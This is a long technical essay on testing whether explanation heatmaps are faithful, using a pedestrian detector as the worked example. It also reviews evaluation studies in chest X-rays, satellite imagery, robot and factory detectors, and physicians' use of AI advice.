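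Researchers used to skip testing their explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a review of radiology studies from 2016 to 2021, in which only one of the 179 studies that used explanations formally measured their quality. Several groups have since published evaluation frameworks and checklists, mostly for medicine. These differ on some important points, but much of their advice also applies to a pedestrian detector.

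### The use and the claim

The developer first writes down the intended task, which is to brake for people in the car's path whether or not they are on a crossing. The operating conditions are city streets by day and night, in dry weather and rain, with one type of camera. The worst harm is hitting a person the detector missed. Braking hard for an empty crossing could also cause a rear-end collision. The task, conditions and harms determine which cases the test needs and which errors matter most.

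A test also needs to name the users of the explanations. Here they are the engineers who decide whether to release a new version and the safety assessor who reviews their decision. The driver never sees a heatmap, because the car has to brake too quickly. Naming the users matters because their priorities can differ. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study with 112 clinicians and developers in which the developers prioritized understanding the model and the clinicians prioritized clinical plausibility.

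Two of the frameworks begin similarly. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, by Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), makes the purpose of the explanation the first of its 14 items. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes a scorecard that records the audience, the task and the model.

Next, the developer states what a heatmap has to establish, as a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, the claim could be that if a heatmap puts at least four times as much positive attribution on the person as on the crossing, the detection depends on the person and not on the crossing. We say that such a heatmap "clears" the detection. A claim like "the heatmap shows what the detector looks at" is too vague to test.

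Two edits test the claim. The detection should remain if the developer paints plain road over the stripes, and disappear if the developer removes the person but leaves the crossing. The heatmap fails if it marks a detection as sound but either edit gives the wrong result. The edits have to look realistic, for the same reasons that grey squares make a poor test. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) similarly advise filling a removed area with neighbouring tissue instead of a solid colour.

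Heatmaps are still useful to the developer even if the edits can settle the question, because someone has to make and check each edit, while software can produce a heatmap for every detection. A heatmap may also point to a cue that nobody thought to edit. The engineers can use edits on a sample of cases to judge how far to trust the heatmaps on the rest.

The developer should also record the technical choices behind the heatmaps. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this, including the exact output explained, the baseline, the random seeds and any clipping or smoothing before display. These choices can affect the result, since a heatmap may no longer reach the ratio of four to one if, for example, the software clips the highest attributions.

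### Choosing the cases

A set of cases is representative if the developer chose it by a rule that gives every kind of situation in the operating conditions a known chance of selection. A random sample of recorded drives would qualify, but it might contain very few rainy nights. A better method is to sample each condition separately, take extra cases from the rare ones, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in use.

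Within each condition, the developer needs ordinary cases, such as an adult on a crossing, and rare ones, such as a person in a wheelchair. The developer also needs hard cases, such as someone in dark clothing behind a parked car. A detector that relies partly on the crossing's stripes may still detect an easily visible person without them, so the fault may appear only in the hard cases.

The set must include cases where the detector is wrong. If it misses 1% of pedestrians, a random sample of 1,000 pedestrians contains only about ten misses, so the developer should collect more misses and report them separately. A missed person produces no detection, but the developer can still explain the pedestrian score where the person stood. Brankovic and colleagues recommend comparing explanations for correct and incorrect outputs. If the heatmaps look the same for both, engineers can't use them to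 spot errors.

Benchmark images are convenient but seldom match the conditions of real use. The objects in them tend to be near the centre, whereas a pedestrian stepping off the kerb may be at the edge of the picture. Examples picked for display are even less informative. If a method is right half the time, a developer who makes 20 heatmaps will have about ten good ones and can show only those.

Data from one site share the same cameras, road markings and recording methods. Images held back from that data for testing share them too, as with the hospital marker. Innani and colleagues report that most studies of explanations in pathology still test them on images from the institution that supplied the training data.

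*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that results on held-out images can be misleading. Its detector of AI-generated photographs scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out images, but the real and generated photographs had different file formats. When the researchers converted the generated photographs to the same format as the real ones, the score fell to 0.7254.

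### A detector with a known fault

If the real detector never relies on crossings, a heatmap that always marks the person will always pass the test. The developer therefore needs a positive control, a detector known to have the fault. To make one, the developer trains a second detector on images in which every person is on a crossing and every crossing has a person on it. If this detector reports pedestrians on empty crossings, it has learned the shortcut, and its heatmaps should mark the stripes.

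Other researchers have planted simpler cues. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), each training image has a grey patch in a random corner, and the patch's shade matches the label exactly. In the test images, the shade is unrelated to the label. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes planting a patch in training images and then adding it to test images of ships to see whether the network would call them dogs. The experiment used four shares of patched training images, which is useful because an explanation method may reveal complete reliance on a cue but miss partial reliance.

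The developer also needs a detector without the fault for comparison, trained on people both on and off crossings. Adebayo and colleagues found with hospital tags that heatmaps can mark a cue almost as clearly in a network that hardly uses it as in one that relies on it. If the heatmaps mark the stripes in 90% of cases for the faulty detector and 85% for the other, they barely help tell the two apart.

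Sarpong and Commey point out that a planted shortcut has to match the suspected fault. Heatmaps that reveal reliance on crossings may not reveal reliance on street lamps or reflections from a wet road.

### Explanations made without the model

A useful heatmap should do better than an image made without using the model, such as random noise, a fixed central blob or the output of an edge detector. These trivial explanations can do surprisingly well on measures of location. *READ* (2026), a paper on video models, reports a score of 0.70 for a central blob and 0.44 for a random map. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) also reports that a central map beat a random one.

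Some tests of explanations are too easy to pass. If a test checks whether an explanation points inside the box around an object, and the box covers 60% of the picture, a random point passes 60% of the time. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks. The Grad-CAM family often scored best when the target was a box, but a check against the objects' exact outlines showed that these scores mostly reflected how easy the test was.

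For a pedestrian detector, the most important trivial explanation is the detector's own box, coloured in. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) describes measures that check whether the heatmap's highest point lies inside the box around the object, or how much of the heatmap lies inside it. If the detector places its boxes accurately, the coloured-in boxes score almost perfectly on both. Anyone relying on them would also clear almost every detection, including those of the faulty detector, so the developer shouldn't accept a heatmap just because it is in the right place.

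Kuturin and colleagues instead remove the region each map highlights and measure the change in the detector's score. They accept a method only if the change is greater than for the best trivial map, with the confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero. Including several trivial maps is worthwhile because the hardest one to beat depends on the images. On fully generated photographs, their central blob did worse than random noise. They stress that passing this test doesn't prove that a heatmap is faithful.

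Concept explanations need a different test, which compares the concept vector with a deliberately misaligned one. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes such a vector, trained to detect features that often accompany the concept but aren't necessary for it. If the vector for "person" behaves no differently from one trained on things that often accompany people, the "person" vector is weak evidence that the detector recognises people.

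### Setting the pass mark

The developer should fix the pass mark before seeing any results, because afterwards they can usually find a measure or a group of images on which a favourite method does well. Testing many methods also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If 17 useless methods each have an independent 2.5% chance of passing, there is a 35% chance that at least one does. The developer should therefore choose a method using one set of cases and confirm the result on another.

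None of the frameworks sets a threshold that suits every use. Lago and colleagues set none and say that each application must justify its own. Brankovic and colleagues also make thresholds depend on the purpose. Innani and colleagues tie the kind of evidence to the risk. They say that looking at heatmaps may be enough for low-risk uses, but that moderate-risk uses should require measurements of faithfulness, and high-risk uses several methods and tests across sites.

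A braking system is clearly high-risk, so our developer might require 95% confidence that, in every condition, no more than 1% of cleared detections fail the edits. The developer might also require that the heatmaps clear no more than 5% of the faulty detector's detections. The developer has to justify these figures by the harm a wrongly cleared detection could cause and the chance that another test would catch the fault.

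### How many cases are enough?

Suppose that the developer tests 60 independent cases from rainy nights and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 cases, this limit is about 4.9%, so the heatmaps could be wrong in almost one case in 20 on rainy nights. To lower it to 1%, the developer needs 299 cases without a failure.

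Pooling the conditions hides this weakness. Suppose that the complete test has 1,000 cases and no failures:

| Condition | Independent cases | Failures | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 600 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Day, rain | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Night, dry | 140 | 0 | 2.1% |
| Night, rain | 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| All conditions pooled | 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

The pooled limit easily meets the 1% pass mark, but three of the four conditions do not. The 0.3% figure is correct for this mixture of cases, only 6% of which come from rainy nights. If the true rate were 4.9% on rainy nights and zero otherwise, the overall rate would be 0.3%. In a city where 20% of detections occur on rainy nights, the overall rate would be nearly 1%, and the rate for a pedestrian on a rainy night would still be 4.9%.

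Each limit in the table could also be too low, and with four independent conditions, the chance that at least one limit is too low can reach about 19%. To be 95% confident that all four rates are below 1%, the developer needs about 440 clean cases in each condition.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Sixty video frames from six drives are not independent, because neighbouring frames show the same person on the same street. If the drive alone determines whether the heatmap fails, the developer has only six independent cases and the limit is 39%. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited photographs of 217 scenes, so they resampled whole scenes to calculate most of their confidence intervals.

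The developer should also decide in advance what to do about a failure. If one case fails, it takes 473 cases in total to bring the limit down to 1%. Planning for 299 cases and collecting the other 174 only after seeing a failure would be wrong, because it gives the method a second chance to pass. A method with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### From the model to the workplace

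All the tests so far involve only the detector and its heatmaps. They are relatively easy to repeat and show whether the heatmaps describe the detector correctly, but engineers could still misread a faithful heatmap.

To test whether heatmaps help engineers spot faulty detectors, the developer can show them heatmaps from sound and faulty detectors, in random order and without labels, and ask which detectors they would release. The number of correct decisions is better evidence than whether the engineers like the heatmaps. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists both kinds of measure, from agreement that a system "seems capable" to readers' accuracy before and after AI support. Engineers in an experiment may look more carefully than usual because they know that some detectors are faulty.

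A workplace test covers the whole decision by comparing releases made with and without heatmaps. It measures how many faulty versions are caught, how many sound versions are delayed and how many hours the reviews take. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of medical imaging, recommends similar measures for clinics, including diagnostic accuracy, time to a decision and whether clinicians avoid trusting incorrect predictions. Sarpong and Commey warn that studies with users are expensive and have low statistical power. A company with four releases a year would wait a long time for enough results. To get them sooner, it could add known faulty versions to the ordinary review queue, provided that a separate check prevents their release.

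The frameworks differ on which tests should come first. Lago and colleagues check whether heatmaps stay consistent after small changes to the image, then whether they are plausible, and then whether they are faithful. Only methods that pass all three go on to tests with clinicians. This saves experts' time, but requiring plausibility could reject heatmaps that faithfully mark the crossing. Testing faithfulness first would make more sense for finding shortcuts. The "correctness" item in the checklist by Brankovic and colleagues has the same problem, since for images it also compares explanations with regions known to be relevant.

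Requiring consistency can also be a mistake, because a detector can reach the same answer from different evidence, and a faithful heatmap should then change. Lago and colleagues tested two methods on 150 synthetic mammograms and found that the heatmaps varied with radiation dose and image rotation, although the detector's accuracy was stable. They treat this variation as a weakness of the methods, but it could reflect changes in the evidence the detector used.

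Brankovic and colleagues suggest combining several methods by majority vote or a weighted sum, but this could reinforce a mistake if the methods all miss the same thing, as with the duplicate hospital markers. Innani and colleagues also count agreement between methods as stronger evidence, but their advice is safer because they recommend reporting a gradient method and a perturbation method together and describing any disagreement. Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers the mathematical choices in more detail than the clinical checklists do, but it has no item for who will use the explanation, so the developer needs both kinds of checklist.

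### Testing after release

A test result applies only to the detector, explanation method and operating conditions tested. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that both explanations and predictions may get worse on images from a different scanner. Before changing the car's camera, the developer can mount the old and new ones side by side and record the same streets, so that any difference in the heatmaps comes from the cameras rather than the scenes.

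Retraining a model also calls for a new test of its explanations. Kuturin and colleagues found no heatmap that beat a random map on one version of their detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. On a later version that reacted to more of the edits, 12 of 17 maps beat the random one on edited photographs. A change of architecture can also matter: Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Brankovic and colleagues recommend training several versions with different random seeds, which shows before release how much retraining may change the explanations.

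In *Explain and Monitor Deep Learning Models for Computer Vision using Obz AI*, Chung and Binda (2025) describe their program, which saves heatmaps along with the images and predictions while a system is in use. Its automatic alarm for unusual cases uses features of the images, not the heatmaps. If the detector began to rely on crossings in ordinary-looking scenes, a person would have to notice this in the stored heatmaps.

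The developer could instead monitor a number calculated from each heatmap, such as the attribution on the person divided by the total attribution on the person and the crossing. Suppose this share averaged 0.90 in the release test, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average of 100 independent detections then has a standard error of 0.01, so a weekly average below 0.87 would justify an investigation. The developer should calculate the average separately for each camera and condition, because pooling here would also hide a change on rainy nights.

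The average may have fallen because an update changed the detector, or because the car is driving in a district with brighter road markings. To find out, the developer can run the current software on a fixed set of old images. If the heatmaps for those images haven't changed, the cause is probably the new scenes or the camera. Repeating the edits on recent images would then show whether the detector relies more on the crossing.

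A steady average can also be misleading, because the heatmaps may fail to show some problems. And if the detector misses a person altogether, there is no detection to explain, so this monitor records nothing. To find missed pedestrians, the developer needs people to review a random sample of frames, or a second sensor that detects pedestrians independently.

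## What have tests in real applications found?

Chest X-rays are convenient for testing heatmaps because radiologists can mark where a disease is and researchers can compare those marks with the heatmap. Heatmaps are harder to test on satellite images and factory camera images, partly because one image can show several things that the model has to report.

### Chest X-rays

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists at locating ten findings, including an enlarged heart, a pneumothorax and medical devices. The methods were Grad-CAM, two methods related to it, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, occlusion, and DeepLIFT, which carries the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score backwards through the network. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black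 box'*, a radiology news report, the team used three kinds of convolutional network and trained an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination of network and method.

Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test images, and three others did the same to provide a human benchmark. One measure was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the most representative point of a heatmap, or of a benchmark outline, fell inside the first two radiologists' outline. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, report that across nine of the findings the hit rate averaged 59.9% for one network's heatmaps and 80.1% for the benchmark radiologists. According to the summary in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

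Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* quotes Rajpurkar's conclusion that the heatmaps were not reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions, although some clinics already used them for quality assurance. The hit rates support his conclusion, but they don't show whether the heatmaps misrepresented what the networks relied on or the networks used evidence outside the outlines.

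Gosai and colleagues tested newer models on the same X-rays by asking them where each finding was. GPT-5 was right in 49.7% of cases, GPT-4 in 39.1% and MedGemma, a medical model, in 17.7%. GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed anatomical location and poorly on those whose location varies from patient to patient. A model can correctly locate an enlarged heart, for example, without using much of the image, because the heart is in about the same place in most patients.

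A 2026 audit from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared the heatmaps of four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) with regions that radiologists had marked. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw pretty heatmaps"), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the audit used three public datasets and an extra sample of patients with pneumothorax. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped best with the radiologists' regions, followed by those of MedGemma and the two LLaVA models.

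In typical cases, however, the heatmaps were no more accurate than simple anatomical templates, which mark where a finding usually appears. Only MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located findings from the image itself, and they did so only when the finding was in an unusual place.

Unusual cases matter because a method can score well overall while missing all of them. If 90 of 100 patients have a finding in the usual place and 10 have it elsewhere, a template that always marks the usual place is right 90 times. A model that finds the true location in 80% of each group is right 80 times, so it looks worse than the template. But the model gets eight of the ten unusual cases right, while the template gets none.

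The New Indian Express also reports that the models in the audit located disease less accurately when the researchers removed diagnostic information. The researchers suggest that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. That is possible, but a diagnosis also indicates which of several abnormalities to mark, so accuracy should drop even if the models don't diagnose first.

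As part of the audit, two radiologists also rated the heatmaps for 124 cases. They preferred MedGemma's, although MAIRA-2's had better overlap. The researchers suggest that radiologists want to see the area around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broad heatmap may be more useful to them than a tight one. With only two readers, the preference could also reflect personal taste. The press reports give the rankings without the scores, so the size of the differences is unclear.

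Neither the overlap nor the ratings can show whether a model used the region it marked. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested this by covering X-rays patch by patch and recording which patches changed the prediction. They also measured how well heatmaps for these X-rays matched radiologists' boxes in 637 cases from PadChest and radiologists' outlines in 643 cases from CheXlocalize, the dataset from the 2022 study.

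A heatmap counted as faithful only if the model used the image and its attention fell on the patches that changed the answer. None of the vision-language models met both conditions. The first condition matters because some models hardly use the X-ray, as Lotfinia and colleagues showed by swapping images.

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran two ordinary X-ray classifiers through the same tests as a positive control. The heatmaps for both did better than shuffled maps on every measure, so it was possible to pass the tests. But covering one patch at a time misses redundant evidence, such as the duplicate hospital markers, so a heatmap that correctly marks such evidence could look unfaithful.

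### Satellite and aerial scenes

A satellite image may show fields, forest and a town together, with no background in the usual sense. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) examined how this affects heatmaps and the tests used to evaluate them. The paper cites a review of about 200 publications in the field, of which only 16 tested their explanations numerically.

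Klotz and colleagues trained convolutional networks on each of three datasets to list every type of land in an image. The images came from ten European countries in the first dataset, from Thailand, Indonesia and India in the second, and from China in the third. They contained between 1.7 and 3.0 land types on average, and each pixel covered between half a metre and ten metres of ground. The researchers explained the networks' answers with occlusion, LIME, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT.

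Masking works poorly when the evidence is spread over the whole image. In one picture of farmland, covering part of the fields with a black rectangle raised the network's score for farmland from 0.90 to 0.99. The score was still 0.38 when most of the picture was black. The remaining fields provide the same evidence as the hidden ones, and the black area may itself raise or lower the score.

This also distorts the deletion test. In another picture, Klotz and colleagues removed the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest for farmland. The farmland score was still 0.64 after they had removed half of all pixels. The score for a land type that fills a small corner would fall much sooner, so heatmaps for small areas do better on the test than equally faithful ones for large areas.

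Tests of location have the opposite problem, because when forest fills the image, every pixel lies inside it and any heatmap gets a perfect score, even random noise. Measures of simplicity are also flawed, because they are based on the assumption that a good explanation marks only a few pixels. For one image of forest, the occlusion heatmap marked nearly all the trees and scored 0.08, while the relevance propagation heatmap marked a small patch and scored 0.47. The occlusion heatmap is just as easy to understand and arguably describes the image better.

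Relevance propagation can mislead viewers. It divides the class score among the pixels, so a large area gets less per pixel than a small one with the same score. In an image with farmland and a town, the network gave both land types nearly the same score, but the highest pixel value was 0.02 in the farmland map and 0.18 in the town map. Someone who viewed both maps on the same colour scale would think the evidence for farmland was much weaker.

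To find out which tests were reliable, Klotz and colleagues added noise to the images or to the networks' weights. A reliable test should give similar results after noise that leaves the predicted class unchanged, and different results after noise that changes it. They combined these two requirements into a reliability score from 0 to 1. The table shows six of their ten tests. The last two columns are averages over the three datasets, and higher values are better.

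| What the test measures | Reliability | Best heatmap method | Random heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the heatmap after slight noise | 0.79 | 1.00 (DeepLIFT) | 0.61 |
| Average change in the heatmap after slight noise | 0.68 | 0.77 (Grad-CAM) | 0.85 |
| Effect of randomising the network's weights | 0.68 | 0.61 (DeepLIFT) | 0.26 |
| Fall in the score as the top-ranked segments disappear | 0.60 | 0.61 (Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT) | 0.47 |
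| Correlation between attributions and falls in the score | 0.56 | 0.73 (occlusion) | 0.40 |
| Share of top-ranked pixels inside the land type | 0.51 | 0.57 (Grad-CAM) | 0.50 |

Klotz and colleagues conclude that the stability tests, in the first two rows, suit satellite images best. These tests can identify unstable heatmaps, but even a reliable stability test can't show that a stable heatmap is true to the network. Random noise scored better than every real method on average change, because noise has much the same statistics whatever the image shows. On the largest change, noise still beat LIME on all three datasets.

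The correlation test and the segment test were less reliable, but both rated every real method above random noise on all three datasets. Some of their weakness may be repairable. In an experiment on the European images, Klotz and colleagues changed how the segment test removes parts of the picture. When the test replaced the top-ranked segments first, its reliability was 0.61 using black and 0.64 using the average colour. Replacing the lowest-ranked segments first, again using the average colour, raised reliability to 0.75. This order keeps the most informative areas visible until late in the test.

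The rankings of the methods depend on the settings. Klotz and colleagues used common defaults, including a black baseline and an occlusion window of 50 by 50 pixels, which covers about a sixth of a 120-by-120-pixel image. A black baseline sets pixels to zero, but satellites also record light that people can't see, and zero is a strange value for some of these measurements. In a thermal image, for example, a patch of zeros is physically meaningless, so it doesn't represent an absence of evidence.

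### Robots and factory inspection

A classifier gives one score per class for the whole image, but an object detector gives many detections, each with the corners of a box $L$, a probability $O$ that the box contains any object, and a list of class probabilities $P$. If a robot's camera sees two workers, hiding one of them leaves the highest score for "person" almost unchanged because the detector still finds the other. A masking method for classifiers would therefore assign almost no importance to the hidden worker's pixels.

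D-RISE solves this by following one particular detection. Like RISE, it hides random parts of the image many times. After each run, it compares the original detection with every new one:

$$s = \text{IoU}(L, L') \times \cos(P, P') \times O'$$

Here $\text{IoU}$ is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, $\cos$ measures how similar the class probabilities are, and symbols with a prime describe the new detection. A mask's score is the highest $s$ among its detections. If the detector finds the worker again with an $\text{IoU}$ of 0.9, identical class probabilities and $O' = 0.9$, the mask scores 0.81. If the detector finds only the other worker and the boxes don't overlap, the mask scores 0. Pixels get a high attribution if they were visible in the masks with high scores.

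*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* proposes a variant called D-MFPP, which divides the picture into superpixels at several scales and hides random selections of them. Its masks can therefore follow the outline of an arm or a battery, whereas RISE masks come from a random grid and can cut through objects anywhere. Because the outlines differ in every picture, the program has to make new masks for each one.

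The paper also adapts the deletion test into D-Deletion, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how similar the remaining detections are to the original, including in location. The researchers tried both ideas with YOLOv8, a family of fast detectors, in a workspace that people share with robots and in an area where robots assemble battery kits. They varied the number of masks, the detector size and the image resolution.

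D-Deletion reportedly worked well when a scene contained several objects of the same class, and D-MFPP was a promising alternative to D-RISE when fewer masks were used. Using fewer masks is practical because the detector has to run once for every mask, but a factory that can run it thousands of times per picture has less reason to switch.

D-Deletion still depends on the value that replaces the removed pixels. It can also give quite a good score to an uninformative heatmap, such as one that simply colours in the detector's own box, because deleting the whole worker first makes the detection disappear. To find out whether the detector relies on a worker's body or on a yellow line painted on the floor nearby, someone would have to test the two separately.

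### Driving

The evidence from driving is much weaker. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* reports few real industrial uses of explanations for detectors. One of its few examples is a study that built Grad-CAM into a YOLO detector and tried it on public and private images from front-collision and rear-view cameras. One study is not enough to establish whether heatmaps for pedestrians, signs or obstacles are faithful on the road.

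The results from the robots may not carry over either. A car's camera moves, and it has to work in rain and darkness. Crowds also create a problem for the similarity score. Suppose two pedestrians stand so close that their boxes overlap by half. If a mask hides one of them and the detector misses that person, the neighbour's box can still score $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. The heatmap would then understate how much the detection depended on the hidden pedestrian. A test on road images should therefore include crowds and check both whether the person is still detected and how similar the boxes are.

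### Does overlap with an expert measure reasoning?

Even in medicine, where radiologists know which evidence should count, a heatmap's overlap with experts' markings by itself measures only how plausible the heatmap is. If the model used a hospital marker instead of the lesion, a heatmap that overlaps perfectly with the lesion is false, because a faithful one would highlight the marker.

Imran, Lee and Lee (2026) treat the two as closely related in *MATEX*. Their method combines attention from several layers with spatial priors (expectations about where the finding named in the text should be). It matched experts' markings better than an earlier method, and they describe its explanations as more faithful. But the priors could improve the match without making the explanations describe the model any better. In the extreme case, the method would draw an anatomical template, and the Hyderabad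 audit found that templates do well on typical patients.

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own radiology model, objects to overlap for a different reason. A model can rely on the right region even if its attention map doesn't follow the edge of the lesion. The report therefore measures how often attention reached the clinically relevant region, which was in 90.2% of chest X-rays and 78.7% of bone and joint images.

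The objection to exact outlines is fair. If a heatmap of 8 by 8 cells is stretched over an image of 256 by 256 pixels, each cell covers 1,024 pixels. When a lesion of 100 pixels lies within one cell, a heatmap made of whole cells can do no better than mark exactly that cell, which gives an overlap of only 100/1,024, or about 10%.

A looser measure still reveals little about the model's reasoning. The report distinguishes search errors, in which attention doesn't reach the relevant area, from cognition errors, in which it does but the answer is wrong. This comparison with human readers works only if attention shows which evidence the model used, and attention weights don't establish that. The report also notes that the map moves when the question changes from a pneumothorax to broken ribs, but it would move in the same way if the model just used a template for each question.

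Overlap can test faithfulness if researchers first show that the model's answer depends on the marked region. Xiong and colleagues did this by editing the X-rays, but few of their cases passed the check, so this kind of test needs a large collection of images to start with.

### What a mismatch can mean

When a heatmap lies outside the area an expert marked, the model may be using the wrong evidence. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) describes a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. A radiologist graded 116 of its attention maps from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the disease. About 54% were acceptable and 27% were off target, mostly because they highlighted medical hardware. Seriously ill patients often have tubes and wires, so a model that predicts urgency could easily use hardware as a shortcut.

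The maps alone can't confirm this. They come from an 8-by-8 attention grid, and a model can give a bright metal object a lot of attention even if the object doesn't affect the answer. The paper's case for attention over Grad-CAM is that Grad-CAM doesn't reflect the model's actual decision pathway, but attention has the same weakness. Removing the hardware with an image editor and repeating the prediction would be a better test. If the predicted urgency fell, the 27% would be the most useful heatmaps in the study.

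Processing a heatmap can also shift what it highlights. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) found that some attention maps for tissue images highlighted the edge of the marked area instead of its centre. One cause was the smoothing applied to every map, which spreads attention into neighbouring patches. The effect is strongest when the marked area is small. Researchers can check for it by comparing the maps before and after smoothing.

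The explanation method may also be unable to mark the right area. Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, marked most of a lung when the evidence was a small nodule, and large parts of the chest when it was a piece of metal. MedFocus can only choose from a fixed list of anatomical regions, so it would mark too much even for a model that used only the nodule. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless attribute the broad maps to the models.

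A model with a built-in explanation removes some of this uncertainty. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that classifies each patch of an X-ray separately and combines the results, so its map shows the numbers that produced the answer. On the ten findings from the 2022 study, it distinguished patients with and without a finding almost as well as a conventional network, scoring 0.907 against 0.908 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The radiologists were still substantially better at locating the findings. The heatmap method can't be the cause of a mismatch in this case, but the map doesn't show what the network recognised within a patch.

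Finally, the expert's marking may be wrong or incomplete, as radiologists found with many of the boxes that Lotfinia and colleagues used. Real evidence can also lie outside an accurate box. For example, a collapsed lung can pull the windpipe to one side, and a model can correctly treat the displaced windpipe as evidence of disease. Its heatmap would look wrong if the radiologist had marked only the collapsed part of the lung.

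## Do explanations help people catch the model's mistakes?

Human oversight, which some laws require, prevents harm only if the person overseeing a model notices when it is wrong. A faithful explanation could help, but only if people understand and act on it. In several experiments, explanations have helped people accept a model's correct advice, but there is much less evidence that they help people reject wrong advice.

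### Following and overruling

Appropriate reliance requires people both to follow right advice and to overrule wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, which leads people to follow wrong advice. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject right advice. An experiment therefore has to measure what happens in both situations. If a share $q$ of the advice is right, a person's overall accuracy is

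$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

where $a$ is the person's accuracy when the advice is right and $b$ is the person's accuracy when it is wrong.

Suppose a tool diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly. A radiologist who accepts every diagnosis is right 80 times. A colleague who accepts 72 of the 80 correct diagnoses and corrects 12 of the 20 wrong ones is right 84 times. The first radiologist would probably rate the tool as more trustworthy, but the colleague relies on it more appropriately.

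Many studies measure trust or satisfaction rather than whether people catch mistakes. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found that dermatologists trusted a classifier more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it gave explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 people saw counterfactual images, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But explanations can raise trust in wrong advice as much as in right advice, so neither result shows that people caught more mistakes.

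Accuracy can also mislead, because a physician who gives the right diagnosis after correct advice may have known it already. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers need a group that receives no advice, or a diagnosis from each physician before the advice appears. To measure the effect of the explanation, they also need a group that receives the same advice without the explanation.

### Marked regions and example X-rays

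A team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment published in 2024. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and three quarters of them were residents. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI tool, and the advice was right for six and wrong for two.

Some physicians saw boxes around the regions of the patient's X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. Radiologists prepared all the advice and explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how people respond to explanations, not whether a real model could produce them.

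The table shows the physicians' accuracy and how many errors they would make at these rates in 1,000 cases if 75% of the advice were right.

| | Marked regions | Prototype images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Errors after right advice, per 1,000 cases | 54 | 110 |
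| Errors after wrong advice, per 1,000 cases | 191 | 185 |

Marked regions raised overall accuracy by 5 percentage points, entirely because physicians did better when the advice was right. The difference after wrong advice was not statistically significant, but each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. A rough calculation that treats the 429 assessments as independent gives a 95% range for this difference from 11 points worse to 6 points better with marked regions. The experiment doesn't show that the two explanations are equally safe when the advice is wrong.

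Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so a gain on right advice counted three times as much in overall accuracy. With these accuracies, marked regions would have the better overall accuracy whenever more than a quarter of the advice was right. Overall accuracy also treats all errors alike, so the explanation that scores better on it could still do more harm if wrong advice tends to concern the most dangerous diseases.

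The team also measured how quickly a physician's diagnosis came to agree with the advice, which it called simple trust. Simple trust was higher with marked regions, whether the advice was right or wrong. With marked regions, physicians spent about 19 seconds on right advice and 20 seconds on wrong advice. With prototype images, they spent about 23 seconds on either. We would expect them to spend longer on wrong advice if they had often noticed that something was wrong.

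The team describes this quick agreement as reliance without verification. That is plausible, but speed alone doesn't establish it. A radiologist can check a box around a broken rib, see the fracture and agree within seconds. Even a superficial comparison of two whole X-rays also takes longer than looking at one box.

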